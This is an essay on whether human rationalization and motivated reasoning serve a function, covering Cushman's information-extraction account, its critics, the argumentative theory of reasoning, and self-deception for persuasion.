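# Adaptive accounts of rationalization and motivated reasoning

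## What rationalization is, and what it means to call it useful

To rationalize is to explain an action or conclusion with reasons that did not produce it. For example, a man buys a car because he likes how it looks, then says at home that he bought it because it will hold its value. People often come to believe the reasons they give. In motivated reasoning, a related idea, a person's wishes steer their thinking towards a particular conclusion. Psychologists have studied both for more than a century and have mostly regarded them as faults. Some now argue that such common habits probably have some benefit, though they disagree about what it is. Others think the habits have no benefit and are only by-products of abilities that are useful for other reasons.

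### The two terms

The psychological sense of "rationalization" goes back to Ernest Jones, a British physician who read a paper titled "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in 1908. Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited that paper with both the concept and the term. Jones (1913), who reprinted the talk in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, thought that everyone needs to give a "connected, logical, and continuous account of himself", so when an act might look irrational, the person immediately supplies a plausible but false explanation.

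One of Jones's examples is a man who grows up among Baptists. He decides that it is irrational to hold a belief merely because his friends do, so he examines the evidence and finds it overwhelming. A man from a Catholic family hears the same arguments and thinks them obviously fallacious. Jones's point was that upbringing makes some arguments seem more sensible than they otherwise would. His other example is the treatment of hysteria. For centuries doctors prescribed valerian and other foul-smelling drugs because they believed the smell would drive a wandering womb back to its place. Doctors kept prescribing valerian after the theory was abandoned. Teachers of neurology, who needed a reason to give their students, called it an "antispasmodic", and doctors gave it in a sugar coating to hide the unpleasantness that the old theory had relied on.

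Jones considered using two words, "evasions" for explanations people make mainly for themselves and "rationalisations" for those they make for an audience. He then decided that the line between them was too blurred and that one word would do. Later writers have revived the distinction, because a theory that accounts for private explanations may not account for public ones.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) drew the main distinction used in the modern study of motivated reasoning, between accuracy goals and directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the memories, rules and strategies that seem most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those most likely to yield it. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions,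 though in Philip Tetlock's studies this happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to. Thinking more carefully did not always help, and in one experiment it made people more willing to moderate their predictions because of irrelevant details.

People with directional goals still cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. A student who wants to think that she will do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures, and construct a theory about why someone with her personality is bound to succeed. She does not notice that her search of memory was biased, or that she could have argued the opposite if she had wanted to believe it. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg, called this an "illusion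 of objectivity".

Some researchers say that all reasoning is motivated, since wanting the truth is also a motive. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that the term usually has a narrower sense, covering cases in which directional goals are strong and outweigh accuracy goals. They treat the two goals as separate, so someone can care a great deal about getting the answer right and also badly want a particular answer. Only the narrower sense raises a question about usefulness, because it is easy to see why people would want to be right.

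Rationalization and motivated reasoning overlap but are not the same. Someone who rationalizes has already acted or reached a judgment and looks for reasons to support it. In motivated reasoning, a person wants to reach a particular conclusion but may fail to, as a student who wants to believe she is doing well will if her marks are bad enough.

### Before the act and after it

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes a woman named Dana who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices right away. She thinks a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers. She also thinks that he sold her wet papers last week, so she has been overpaying him, and that almost everyone keeps the change when the mistake is in their favour. If she had seen a stranger keep the money, she would have thought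 it plainly wrong.

Dana reaches her conclusion before she finds reasons for it, but that alone is harmless. If a trade group for ice cream makers publishes a study which finds that ice cream prolongs life, a sensible reader will assume that the study has a flaw and then look for it. Dana's reasoning goes wrong because of a distorting factor, her wish to keep the money. That wish makes her favour the conclusion and lowers the standard that her reasons have to meet, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. It is also not among the reasons she gives. She must be at least half sincere, however, because a deliberate lie to the newspaper seller would not count as rationalization.

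Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two tests. Would Dana be about as confident without the reasons she gave, whether or not she found new ones? Would she still find her original reasons good enough without the wish behind her conclusion? A yes to the first and a no to the second suggest rationalization. Neither test is conclusive, because a motivated reasoner can run out of excuses or happen to find a good argument.

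Dana starts making her excuses before she walks away, and the timing matters. Post hoc rationalization follows the act and cannot alter it. Antecedent rationalization comes before the act and licenses it: if Dana had been unable to think of a passable excuse, she might have handed the bill back. (Schwitzgebel and Ellis use "post hoc" more loosely, for any reasoning that follows a favoured conclusion, so on their usage Dana's reasoning is post hoc as well.)

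The best-known argument that rationalization is useful concerns only the sort that follows an act. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes a person who performs an action and then "concocts the beliefs or desires that would have made it rational". Ellis and Schwitzgebel replied in the same journal that Dana's sort may well be the standard one, and that it is not obvious how Cushman's explanation would extend to it. Jason D'Cruz added in another reply that excuses made in advance help people set aside caution and conscience, often to satisfy desires they already suspect are bad for them. These objections are fair, because a person might learn something by making sense of what he has done, but he has no act to learn from while he is still talking himself into it.

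### How it works and what it is for

Two mid-twentieth-century theories still dominate accounts of how rationalization happens. The more famous is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs or desires that clash with one's own conduct, and people act to relieve it much as they act to relieve hunger. A smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous can stop, which is hard, or can look for articles that criticise the research. People cannot change what they have already done, so to relieve dissonance about a past act they have to change their beliefs or desires.

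In 1967 Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't require discomfort, which he called self-perception. In his view, people have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour, and they work out their attitudes as an onlooker would, by watching what they do. For example, someone notices his own furtive glances and flushed cheeks and concludes that he is falling in love. Strictly speaking, only the person's opinion of what he thinks and wants changes.

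Cushman holds that self-perception theory does not explain two findings. People feel bad when their actions and attitudes clash, and after choosing something they pick it more often in future, which suggests that the preference itself has changed. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper had earlier proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* that Bem's self-perception theory describes what happens when people act more or less in line with their attitudes, while Festinger's dissonance theory describes what happens when they act against them.

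Even if both theories are right, each in its own domain, they don't explain why people are built this way. Cushman compares them to the statement that people eat because they are hungry, which is true but doesn't explain why hunger exists. Hunger exists because food supplies the raw material of metabolism, and animals without the urge to eat lost out to animals with it. A trait's mechanism is how it works, and its function is the benefit that explains why it exists. Some traits have no function in this sense and are by-products, like the sound of a heartbeat, which exists because pumping blood is useful. "People rationalize because inconsistency is unpleasant" describes a mechanism, and it leaves open whether the unpleasantness has a function or is a by-product.

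### Why believe one's own story?

Telling such stories to others has an obvious benefit. A guest who took the last cookie may avoid blame by saying he did it so that nobody else would feel awkward, whether or not he believes it. Cushman finds it hard to explain why people come to believe their own stories, as when a bettor becomes more confident in a horse as soon as he has put money on it.

Such beliefs look harmful. Suppose, to take another of Cushman's examples, that a man wants cookies, believes that they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. The obvious fix is to turn around. If he rationalizes instead, he decides that he never wanted cookies, or that the cookies are in the living room. His beliefs and desires now fit his action, but he has turned a momentary slip into a false belief or a mistaken desire, which he will use in later decisions. An account of rationalization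 therefore has to explain both why people believe their rationalizations and why they let them guide later choices.

People who rationalize may not believe what they tell themselves. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, starts from a principle that most philosophers of belief accept: nobody can knowingly form a belief on grounds he thinks have no bearing on its truth. Offering someone a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat gives him a reason to want the belief, but does not persuade him. Yet a man who says "I'm only a social smoker, so I won't get cancer" seems to be forming a belief in much this way, since he knows his reason is not good enough. D'Cruz concludes that he is engaged in a kind of pretence. In his reply to Cushman, he adds that people sometimes stop pretending when the stakes rise. For example, a scientist who tells herself that her critics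 cannot grasp her original ideas may start to listen as her tenure decision approaches. In such cases the puzzle mostly goes away, because a pretence that people drop when it matters does them little harm. D'Cruz grants that in many other cases people go on believing their rationalizations and acting on them.

### Useful by what standard?

Rationalization could be useful in at least four ways. It might leave people with truer beliefs, help them get what they want, or protect their standing with others. It might also raise their biological fitness, roughly the number of descendants they leave, whether or not it does them any good they would recognise.

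A single rationalization can be useful in one of these senses and harmful in another. D'Cruz imagines a man who lies to his wife about his growing credit card debt and tells himself that the truth would cause her unbearable anxiety. His beliefs are less accurate as a result, since he is wrong about why he keeps quiet and probably wrong about how she would react. His standing may hold up better than if he saw himself clearly, at least for a while, because a husband who sincerely thinks he is sparing his wife makes a better impression than one who knows he is hiding something. But if he most wants to keep his marriage, he is undermining that aim without realizing it. The effect on his fitness is unknown, and D'Cruz allows that rationalization might defeat a person's own aims and still be adaptive.

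Rebekah Gelpi, William Cunningham and Daphna Buchsbaum, also replying to Cushman, argue that a shared belief can give group members the benefits of belonging whether or not it is true. They argue that the bond depends on members being certain that they hold the belief on its merits. Jesse Graham asks whether a useful belief is morally acceptable, which none of the four standards covers. A nation at war may gain loyalty and order from believing that its enemies are evil, but that does not make the belief morally acceptable.

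Cushman claims that rationalization improves fitness. It often fails people, he says, but "on average, over time, it pays". D'Cruz answers that this is an empirical conjecture, which a definition can't settle. Its truth depends on how often people learn something accurate from their own behaviour and how often they form wishful beliefs instead.

### The proposals

Arguments about what rationalization is for use a few terms from the study of learning. Planning is choosing an action by predicting its consequences and weighing them against one's desires. A habit is a learned tendency to act without doing this. People who habitually flip the light switch when they enter a room don't think about whether they need light, and they may do it even when a baby is asleep there. Habits form through reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by reward become more likely. Engineers also train many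 AI agents this way, and they call an agent's mapping from situations to actions its policy. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The chain of thought may or may not contain what determined the answer.

Cushman proposes that rationalization gives people information from habit, instinct and custom that they can use in planning, because the beliefs that would have made an unthinking act sensible are often true. Another proposal is that people produce reasons to persuade others, and persuade better when they believe the reasons themselves. A third is that reasons favouring a plan already under way keep a person from reconsidering it at every step and abandoning it halfway. The by-product view rejects all of these functions. It holds that wishes and the ability to construct arguments are both useful,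 and that rationalization occurs when people's wishes influence their arguments.

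## The argument that explicit reasoning learns from habit, instinct and custom

Cushman thinks people rationalize because some mistakes about why they acted are worth making, and he calls the result of such a mistake a "useful fiction". In his example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid a fall. Suppose she then explains what she did by deciding that heights are dangerous. That isn't why she pulled back, but the belief is true, and she can use it in places where the instinct would not help her.

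### Information in unthinking acts

The argument begins with the claim that planning, instincts, norms and habits all guide behaviour, but only planning works by using beliefs and desires. An instinct is an innate tendency to respond to a situation in a certain way. A norm, as Cushman uses the word, is a similar tendency that a person picks up from other people. Someone might keep kosher to get on with her religious friends, because she believes that God requires it, or because it just feels right. Cushman counts only the last case as a norm.

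Instincts, norms and habits involve no reasoning, but the processes that produce them all favour actions that work. Natural selection shaped people's instincts, cultural evolution shaped their norms, and reward shapes their habits. So what people do without thinking tends to suit their environment. If someone asks which beliefs and desires would have made such an act a good choice, she will tend to arrive at true beliefs and useful desires, even though they played no part in causing the act. Once she adopts them, she can use them in planning.

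For example, a woman recoils from a snake without knowing that many snakes are venomous. She might explain her reaction to herself by deciding that snakes are dangerous, or she might form a desire to avoid them. Either the belief or the desire would improve her later decisions.

Cushman's example of a norm comes from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of these species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants. Cushman says most mothers don't know this in any detail and avoid the food because that is the custom. A mother who decides that the fish must be dangerous can also conclude that she shouldn't touch it, give it to her baby, or feed it to someone who is ill, which the taboo does not cover. She benefits from these further conclusions, since the taboo already keeps her from eating the fish herself.

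In a commentary on the paper, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer went back to the original interviews and found that most of the mothers did believe the foods put their babies at risk. Many also gave other reasons, such as social disapproval. Cushman does not address this in his response to the commentaries. The Fijian case illustrates his idea well but is poor evidence for it, because the mothers could have reached their belief in ways other than the one he describes. Someone may have told them, or they may have seen other women avoid the fish and assumed that those women knew something, which he recognises as a separate route to the same belief.

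### Inferring beliefs from actions

A woman who recoils from a snake could explain it by deciding that snakes breathe fire or shoot crossbows. Cushman needs some reason to expect that she will settle on something true. His answer is that rationalization roughly follows inverse planning, which means inferring the beliefs and desires that would make an observed action rational. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to an action, and inverse planning goes the other way. Psychologists already use it to model how people work out what others are thinking, and computer scientists use a version called inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's goals from what he does. The formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

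P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) P(d, b)

Here d stands for desires, b for beliefs and a for the action. The left side is the probability of a set of desires and beliefs, given the action. The right side is the probability that someone with those desires and beliefs would act that way, multiplied by how plausible they were to begin with. A snake with a crossbow would explain the recoil well, but the last term rules out that explanation because it was implausible from the start.

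Suppose a woman wants to stay healthy and thinks a certain fish has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. She then notices that she passed it over at dinner. She estimates that she would do this with probability 0.9 if the fish were dangerous and 0.3 if it were safe, since people skip dishes for all sorts of reasons. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "dangerous" and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "safe". Because ∝ means "proportional to", she divides each number by their total, 0.36, to get probabilities. Her probability that the fish is dangerous rises to 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25.

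That is a real change, but she still thinks the fish is probably safe. A person who skips the fish once and concludes that it is certainly poisonous is much more confident than the formula allows, and people who rationalize often sound this sure.

Suppose instead that she chose by tossing a coin, so she had a 0.5 chance of skipping the fish whether or not it was dangerous. The two products are 0.05 and 0.45, and her belief stays at 0.1. It also stays at 0.1 if she hates the taste and would have skipped the fish anyway. An action is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Cushman uses this point to explain why laboratory studies, which often trick people into arbitrary choices, tend to find only small changes in attitude.

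The numbers 0.9 and 0.3 describe how a person would act if she were planning, but by assumption she skipped the fish because of a taboo. For the calculation to bring her closer to the truth, taboos must follow a similar pattern, and be about three times as likely to cover a dangerous fish as a safe one. Cushman expects something like this because natural selection and planning both start from an objective and an environment and end with a policy for how to act. Natural selection starts from fitness and the actual environment. Rationalization starts from the resulting policy and works back to desires, which stand in for fitness, and beliefs, which stand in for the environment. It wrongly treats the policy as the work of a planner, but the inference still succeeds if a well-informed planner would have chosen much the same policy. The match need not be perfect. The Fijian taboo also covers some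 harmless relatives of the toxic species, and the 0.3 allows for such mistakes.

The match can also disappear. Suppose the fish used to be toxic because of something it ate, and that food has since vanished from the reef. Women still avoid the fish, whether or not it is toxic now, so their avoidance is no longer evidence of danger. The right belief is still 0.1. A woman who uses the old figures will get 0.25, and she cannot tell from her calculation that they are out of date.

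### How habits can supply new subgoals

Habits are a harder case for the argument than instincts or norms. Instincts and norms draw on the experience of ancestors and neighbours, which a person may not share. A habit comes from her own experience, and she learned it from the same rewards that she uses in planning. When she learned to flip a light switch, for example, she also learned that the switch turns on the light, so it is unclear what she could learn from the habit that she doesn't already know.

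For beliefs, Cushman answers that people forget things or never notice them. Someone may remember that he liked a restaurant but not what he ate there. If he has kept the habit but lost the facts behind it, he can try to reconstruct them.

Desires are a harder case, because a man who habitually eats cake might conclude from his behaviour that he likes cake, but he learned that from his first bite. Cushman replies that many actions are valuable only because of what they lead to much later. A chess player ultimately wants only checkmate, and it is hard for her to know what a move in the middle of the game is worth. She can estimate this by planning, but there are too many possible continuations to look very far ahead. Habit learning instead strengthens the moves that came before a win. After many games, her habits may therefore reflect the value of a move better than any calculation she could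 do at the board.

Rationalizing the habit can turn that value into a subgoal. People use subgoals when they plan to make coffee, for example, by grinding beans, finding a filter and heating water. Good subgoals make planning much easier, but researchers who study this kind of planning regard how people discover them as a major unsolved problem. Cushman imagines a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving because doing so has won her points. When she makes sense of this, she says that she was trying to press her advantage while her opponent was on the defensive. She already wanted to win the point and already had the habit. Her explanation gives her an explicit aim, to serve and volley, which she can build into a plan for a match against someone new.

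The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach accept the argument for instincts and norms but reject it for habits. They think a habit either fits the circumstances or misfires. If it fits, it does what the person formed it to do, and the belief and desire that explain it were there all along, so she has nothing to invent. If it misfires, as when she turns on the light in a sleeping baby's room, she will say she forgot about the baby rather than invent a justification. They add that if the cake eater knows he has good reason to stop and carries on anyway, his problem is weakness of will, not mere habit.

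Cushman replies that this is true of only some habits. People form some habits by repeating a deliberate action until it becomes automatic, as a pianist does with a difficult passage. But they also learn the value of an action directly from its history of reward, without any beliefs about how the action produces the reward. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, likewise describe habits as associations in memory that let a context trigger a response directly. They treat habits and goals as separate systems that interact.

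If so, a habit can contain information that a person has never put into words, and the objection fails as a general claim. It does succeed against its two examples, the light switch and the cake eater. Cushman grants that there is nothing new to learn from the light switch, and the cake eater serves mainly to introduce the problem. The important case is the tennis player, whom Berthelette and Kalbach do not discuss. But even if her habit contains useful information, it does not follow that she can extract it by rationalizing. Cushman offers no experiment in which players who explain their habits go on to plan better.

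### Representational exchange

Cushman argues that beliefs can be useful even to a person whose instincts and customs already make her do the right thing, because different ways of storing information suit different purposes. Most people have memorised that 25 + 25 is 50, but have to work out 26 + 52. Working out a sum is slower than remembering it, but the procedure works for any sum, including those a person hasn't memorised. Memorising common sums is still useful to a cashier who makes change all day, because it saves time.

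Habits, instincts and norms resemble the memorised sums, and planning resembles the procedure. Cushman calls the movement of information between such systems representational exchange. Rationalization is one example, in which a tendency to do something becomes a belief or a desire. Information can also move the other way, from planning to habit. A downhill skier who has walked the course imagines skiing it again and again, so that on the day she can react without thinking. Engineers use a similar method, called Dyna, to train artificial learners. Thought experiments in physics are another example of representational exchange. By consulting their intuitive sense of how objects move, people can sometimes arrive at an explicit law, which is harder than intuition to apply to a falling apple but can also be used to land a spacecraft on the moon.

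Cushman thinks the change in desires is more fundamental than the change in beliefs. Reasoning can tell people how to get what they want, but it cannot by itself correct what they fundamentally want. Even someone with perfect knowledge and unlimited time to think could therefore increase her biological fitness by adopting the desires that her instincts imply. The woman who comes to want distance from snakes is probably glad of it, but the argument doesn't guarantee that people will endorse the desires they acquire this way. In his response, Cushman grants that what is fit for nature "may be unfit for ethics".

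### Does rationalization spread mistakes?

Cushman accepts that if every action came from either sound reasoning or error, rationalization would do only harm, because sound reasoning leaves nothing to rationalize and people would rationalize only their errors. A man who wants cookies but walks into the wrong room, for example, would be harmed by rationalizing his mistake. Cushman defends rationalization by arguing that instincts, norms and habits produce actions that people didn't reason their way to but that are not errors. He also predicts that people will learn nothing from an action they can easily dismiss as a misfire. Someone who leaps away from a rubber snake need not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

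The rubber snake is an easy case, though, because anyone can see it is rubber. A person can recognise that an instinct has misfired only if she already knows something about the situation. The less she knows, the more she can learn from her instincts, and the harder it is for her to tell when they are wrong.

Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg argue that such situations are common in modern life. Someone who moves from Boston to Brisbane will soon adjust how he drives, because he drives often and finds out quickly when he gets it wrong. But people rarely make choices about retirement saving, education or marriage, and when they do, they get little feedback and have a great deal to lose. Suppose a young worker notices that his older colleagues rely on their pensions and save little. He copies them without realising it, then finds reasons why he needn't save much. If he knew he was copying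 them, he might notice that they have better pensions than he does, but his rationalization makes that less likely.

The Weinbergs also see a problem with one of Cushman's supporting claims. He thinks that people tend to see all behaviour as rational, even when it isn't, and that this tendency helps them extract information. But it also means that they consider only explanations on which the action made sense, so they never consider one like "I put too little weight on the future". In the formula, an explanation with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however well it fits.

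Cushman concedes that if natural selection fixed how much people trust instinct and custom relative to reasoning, it is hard to imagine that the balance is still right, because the world now changes faster. He suggests that the mind may instead adjust the balance from moment to moment. He also defends custom in general. A child with no inclination to copy anyone would have to work out for herself why bread needs yeast, kneading and an oven, and he would prefer a loaf baked by an obedient apprentice. This is a good reason to think that people do better with their culture than without it, but it doesn't answer the Weinbergs' point that people also rationalize decisions that are unlike baking bread.

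### Self-serving and self-benefitting rationalization

Dana keeps the newspaper seller's $20 bill because she wants the money, so she isn't learning anything from instinct or custom. Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue that rationalization like hers damages discussion. Ordinarily, if someone believes one thing because of another, a critic can change their mind by showing that the reason is false or doesn't support the conclusion. But if the seller proved to Dana that last week's papers were dry, she would find another excuse. Her desire for the money really sustains her conclusion, but it never comes up, so nobody can question it.

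Cushman responds by distinguishing two kinds of rationalization, using terms from a commentary by Tomer Ullman. Self-serving rationalization is a form of motivated reasoning in which people explain their behaviour in ways that make it look good, to others or to themselves. Self-benefitting rationalization transfers information from one system to another. He expects the self-benefitting kind to improve people's reasoning on the whole and the self-serving kind to make it worse.

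Cushman defines each kind by its function. The outcome of a particular case does not show which kind it is, since a flattering story may do a person good and an honest attempt to learn from habit may mislead her. The mechanism may not show it either, because Cushman leaves open whether the two kinds have similar but separate mechanisms or share one that serves both functions.

In making this division, Cushman now concedes that the self-serving kind is more typical, whether or not it is more common, and that his theory does not explain it. "Rationalization is rational" has become a claim about only one kind of rationalization, and he half-jokingly suggests "Self-Reflection Is Useful" as a better title. He says the key question is whether the self-benefitting kind happens at all. Because he separates the two kinds by function, it will often be impossible to tell which kind a single example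 is.

Ullman's commentary offers the start of a test for whether rationalization does more than extract information. People judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. A student who doesn't study for an exam blames the dull material, but decides that a friend who doesn't study is lazy. Inverse planning works the same way on anyone's behaviour, so it gives no reason for this difference. Knowing more about himself than about his friend would not explain why the student's conclusions so regularly favour him. Where this bias appears, he must be doing something besides extracting information.

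There is little evidence that self-benefitting rationalization occurs. Cushman points to research, described by Wim De Neys, on how people solve puzzles. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to say how much the ball costs. Many say ten cents, but the answer is five. Some of those who answer correctly do so immediately and can't explain why until they have thought about it. They are looking for reasons to support an answer they already have, and the reasons they find are sound. This shows that after-the-fact reasoning can lead to the truth. But these people are explaining an answer to a puzzle, not an action, and the finding does not show that they make better decisions afterwards.

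Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle say that if Cushman is right, people should plan better after training in rationalization and worse when something prevents them from rationalizing, and people who rationalize more should make better plans. They found little evidence of this in his paper. They do mention cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients examine why they act and feel as they do. The therapy reduces self-harm and improves problem solving, and Cushman welcomes the example. But a course of therapy changes many things at once, so its success doesn't show that the self-examination helps.

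Other findings count against this argument. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann describe an experiment on moral dilemmas in which the victim's race affected which general principle people endorsed. People then applied the same principle to a second dilemma, with a victim of a different race. Cushman's account requires that people carry their rationalizations into later decisions, and these people did. But they had adopted the principle because of someone's race, so carrying it forward did not improve their reasoning. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier go further and argue that rationalization mainly protects people's reputations.

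Cushman replies that rationalization can be harmful in some situations and useful in others, just as a kitchen knife makes a fist fight worse but is handy for cooking. Psychologists have mostly studied people who rationalize prejudice, violence and other bad conduct, and he asks what they would find if they studied people who rationalize acts of charity. This is a fair point, and it may explain why studies haven't recorded good effects, but it is not evidence that those effects exist.

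### Which system should correct which?

Cushman now agrees with his critics that people also rationalize before they act, and he thinks they can still learn from doing so. A person who feels drawn to something can ask what would make it worth doing, just as she could after doing it. He imagines a diner who is drawn to cake by habit but judges that tea would be better because she has already eaten a lot. She then finds a reason to have cake, which is that it is Lisa's birthday and Lisa would be disappointed if the diner didn't have any.

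But she could just as well keep her reasons as they are and retrain her habits until she automatically asks for tea. Either change would be representational exchange, and either would end the conflict. The theory as first stated doesn't predict which will happen or establish which would be better. Cushman had listed this among the problems he was leaving for later.

Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka raise a related difficulty. They describe someone who walks his dog along the road instead of the river, for partly unconscious reasons, and decides that he must be afraid of the river route. The next day, the same unconscious influences still affect his choice, and so does his new fear. He avoids the river again, and explaining this choice makes him more afraid. If this continues, he will end up terrified without having learned anything new about the river.

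The woman who avoids the fish can make the same mistake. After one dinner, her belief that it is dangerous rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If she treats each further refusal as fresh evidence, it rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.9 after the fourth dinner. But one taboo lies behind all four refusals, so together they provide little more evidence than the first alone. By the later dinners, her own belief is also part of why she refuses, so she is counting it as evidence for itself. A careful reasoner would allow for this, but she would have to know that a taboo was behind her behaviour, and on Cushman's account people who rationalize usually don't know what moved them. His response addresses other parts of this commentary but not the repeated counting of the same evidence.

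Cushman proposes that when two systems conflict, people should rely on whichever one they have more reason to trust. He compares the mind to a company with offices in New York and Los Angeles that wants a single headquarters. Instead of compromising on Topeka, the company should find out which office performs better and move the other one there. Researchers already study how the mind decides whether to act on habit or on planning, a process they call metacontrol. Cushman suggests that the same process could determine which system should learn from the other.

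That may not work as neatly as Cushman hopes. By his own account, people often act on habit because it is quick and takes little effort, even when planning would give a better answer. A driver brakes without thinking because she has no time to deliberate, which doesn't show that her habits are a better guide to the road than her considered judgement. A system that is right to act on in the moment can therefore be wrong to learn from afterwards. A person would need some way to judge the accuracy of her habits separately from their convenience, so that she corrects her beliefs by them only when they are more accurate. Cushman calls this a key area for the theory to develop, and until that happens, the theory cannot predict whether the diner will change her reasons or her habits.

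## The argument that reasons are made to persuade other people

The diner who wants cake can also use her excuse on other people. "It's Lisa's birthday" is a good answer for anyone at the table who heard her say she had eaten enough. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argued in *Why do humans reason?* that the ability to reason evolved mainly because it lets people persuade others and judge other people's attempts to persuade them. If they are right, someone who looks for reasons after reaching a conclusion is using the ability in the normal way.

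### Why listeners check and speakers argue

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean reaching a conclusion while aware of a reason for it. People reach most of their conclusions without knowing how. Philosophers since the ancient Greeks have thought that reasoning helps individuals think better, for instance by correcting their first impressions. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning also leads to new mistakes, and that people who reason about their first impressions tend to justify them. They accept that reasoning sometimes helps a person who is thinking alone, but their claim is about its main function. They compare reasoning to the human foot, which people use for both running and walking but which is better shaped for walking.

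Mercier and Sperber's argument starts from a problem with communication. People will keep talking and listening to each other only if both sides benefit, but a speaker can often gain by misleading a listener. A few signals are reliable in themselves. A stag must be strong to grow large antlers, and anyone who says "I am not mute" must be telling the truth. Most of what people say has no such guarantee, so listeners need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They judge how competent and well-meaning the speaker is, which children start learning to do at about three, and compare the message with what they already believe.

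Vigilance can make listeners reject things that are true. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that the well they share has gone bad. He drank from it yesterday and felt fine, and he hardly knows her. If he ignores her, she can't fool him, but he will go on drinking bad water. If she has no expertise to point to, she can start from things he already believes or can easily check, such as that a dead goat is lying in the stream above the well and that two families who drink from it are ill. Once he accepts these, he will find it harder to deny her conclusion than to agree with it. He can see that her argument is good without having to trust her.

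Arguments therefore help speakers to convince listeners who don't trust them, and help those listeners to learn from the speakers. The two roles call for different kinds of thinking. The woman wants to convince her neighbour, so she should look for reasons that support her own side. She needn't spend much effort on objections, because he will raise any that matter to him, and she can begin with a fairly weak argument and improve it if he isn't satisfied. He has more to lose from being one-sided, because he could be fooled by bad arguments or miss things he needs to know by rejecting good ones. So the theory predicts that people will be biased and a little lazy when they produce reasons, but demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

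Mercier and Sperber also predict that people will reason best when they argue with someone who disagrees, and that people thinking alone about their opinions will mostly prepare to defend them. They further predict that people will lean towards decisions they can justify, even when another choice would serve them better. Psychologists have tested all three predictions.

The prediction about one-sidedness is the most distinctive, because someone who reasoned in order to improve her own beliefs ought to look for objections to them. Psychologists use the terms "confirmation bias" and "myside bias" for the tendency to look for support instead. Mercier and Sperber warn that some searches only look biased in this way. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers will check his trousers first and won't think about his jacket. He does this because it is the quickest way to find out whether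 he is right, not because he is defending a claim. A one-sided search supports their theory only if the person has a position to defend.

### Justifying oneself

In their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber added a second function, which is closer to rationalization in the ordinary sense. They argued that people give reasons for their actions to show that they follow accepted norms. This protects their reputations and helps others know what to expect of them. People choose these reasons for how well they justify the act, and the reasons often have little to do with what caused it.

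In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) objects that if people regularly invent their reasons, it's unclear how anyone could use those reasons to decide whom to trust. He also complains that "it manages one's reputation" is no better as an evolutionary explanation than "we sleep in order to rest". The first objection is more serious. The second seems too strong, since it is fairly clear how a good reputation could help someone find friends, allies and mates.

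Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, suggest a possible answer. They hold that a person who justifies a decision conveys three things: that she shares her listeners' values, that she decided as she did because of those values, and that she will keep following them. The third gives listeners a reason to care about the other two. Suppose a manager turns down an applicant because he reminds her of someone she dislikes, but tells her colleagues that the job needs more experience. Her explanation misleads them about her reason, but it also commits her to that standard, and they will think less of her if she hires an inexperienced friend next month. If she knows this and acts accordingly, they have still learned something true about what she will do.

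This argument also gives a social explanation for why people let their rationalizations guide their later choices, which Cushman's theory seemed especially well suited to explain. According to Altay and Mercier, people do so because others would hold it against them if they broke their word. People particularly dislike those who do things they have condemned in others. The explanation depends on someone remembering what the manager said and noticing what she does next, so it predicts that she will feel freer to act against her excuse among people who never heard it.

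It doesn't explain why she would believe the excuse. She could hire experienced people for years to protect her reputation while privately thinking that experience is overrated.

### Why a speaker might gain by believing it

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), psychologist William von Hippel and evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who believes what he is saying avoids three problems that can give a liar away, which Trivers lists in a quote in Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*. Liars are nervous because they fear the consequences of discovery. They try to hide their nerves, which can make them seem rehearsed. They also have to suppress the truth while inventing something plausible, which takes mental effort.

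Von Hippel and Trivers add that people may punish a self-deceiver less if the truth comes out, since he can honestly say he was mistaken. People who think too well of themselves also seem more confident, which brings social advantages. Von Hippel and Trivers answer the old puzzle of how one person can both deceive and be deceived by proposing that some mental processes are cut off from others. Information could then remain in unconscious memory, for example, without reaching the part of the mind that produces speech.

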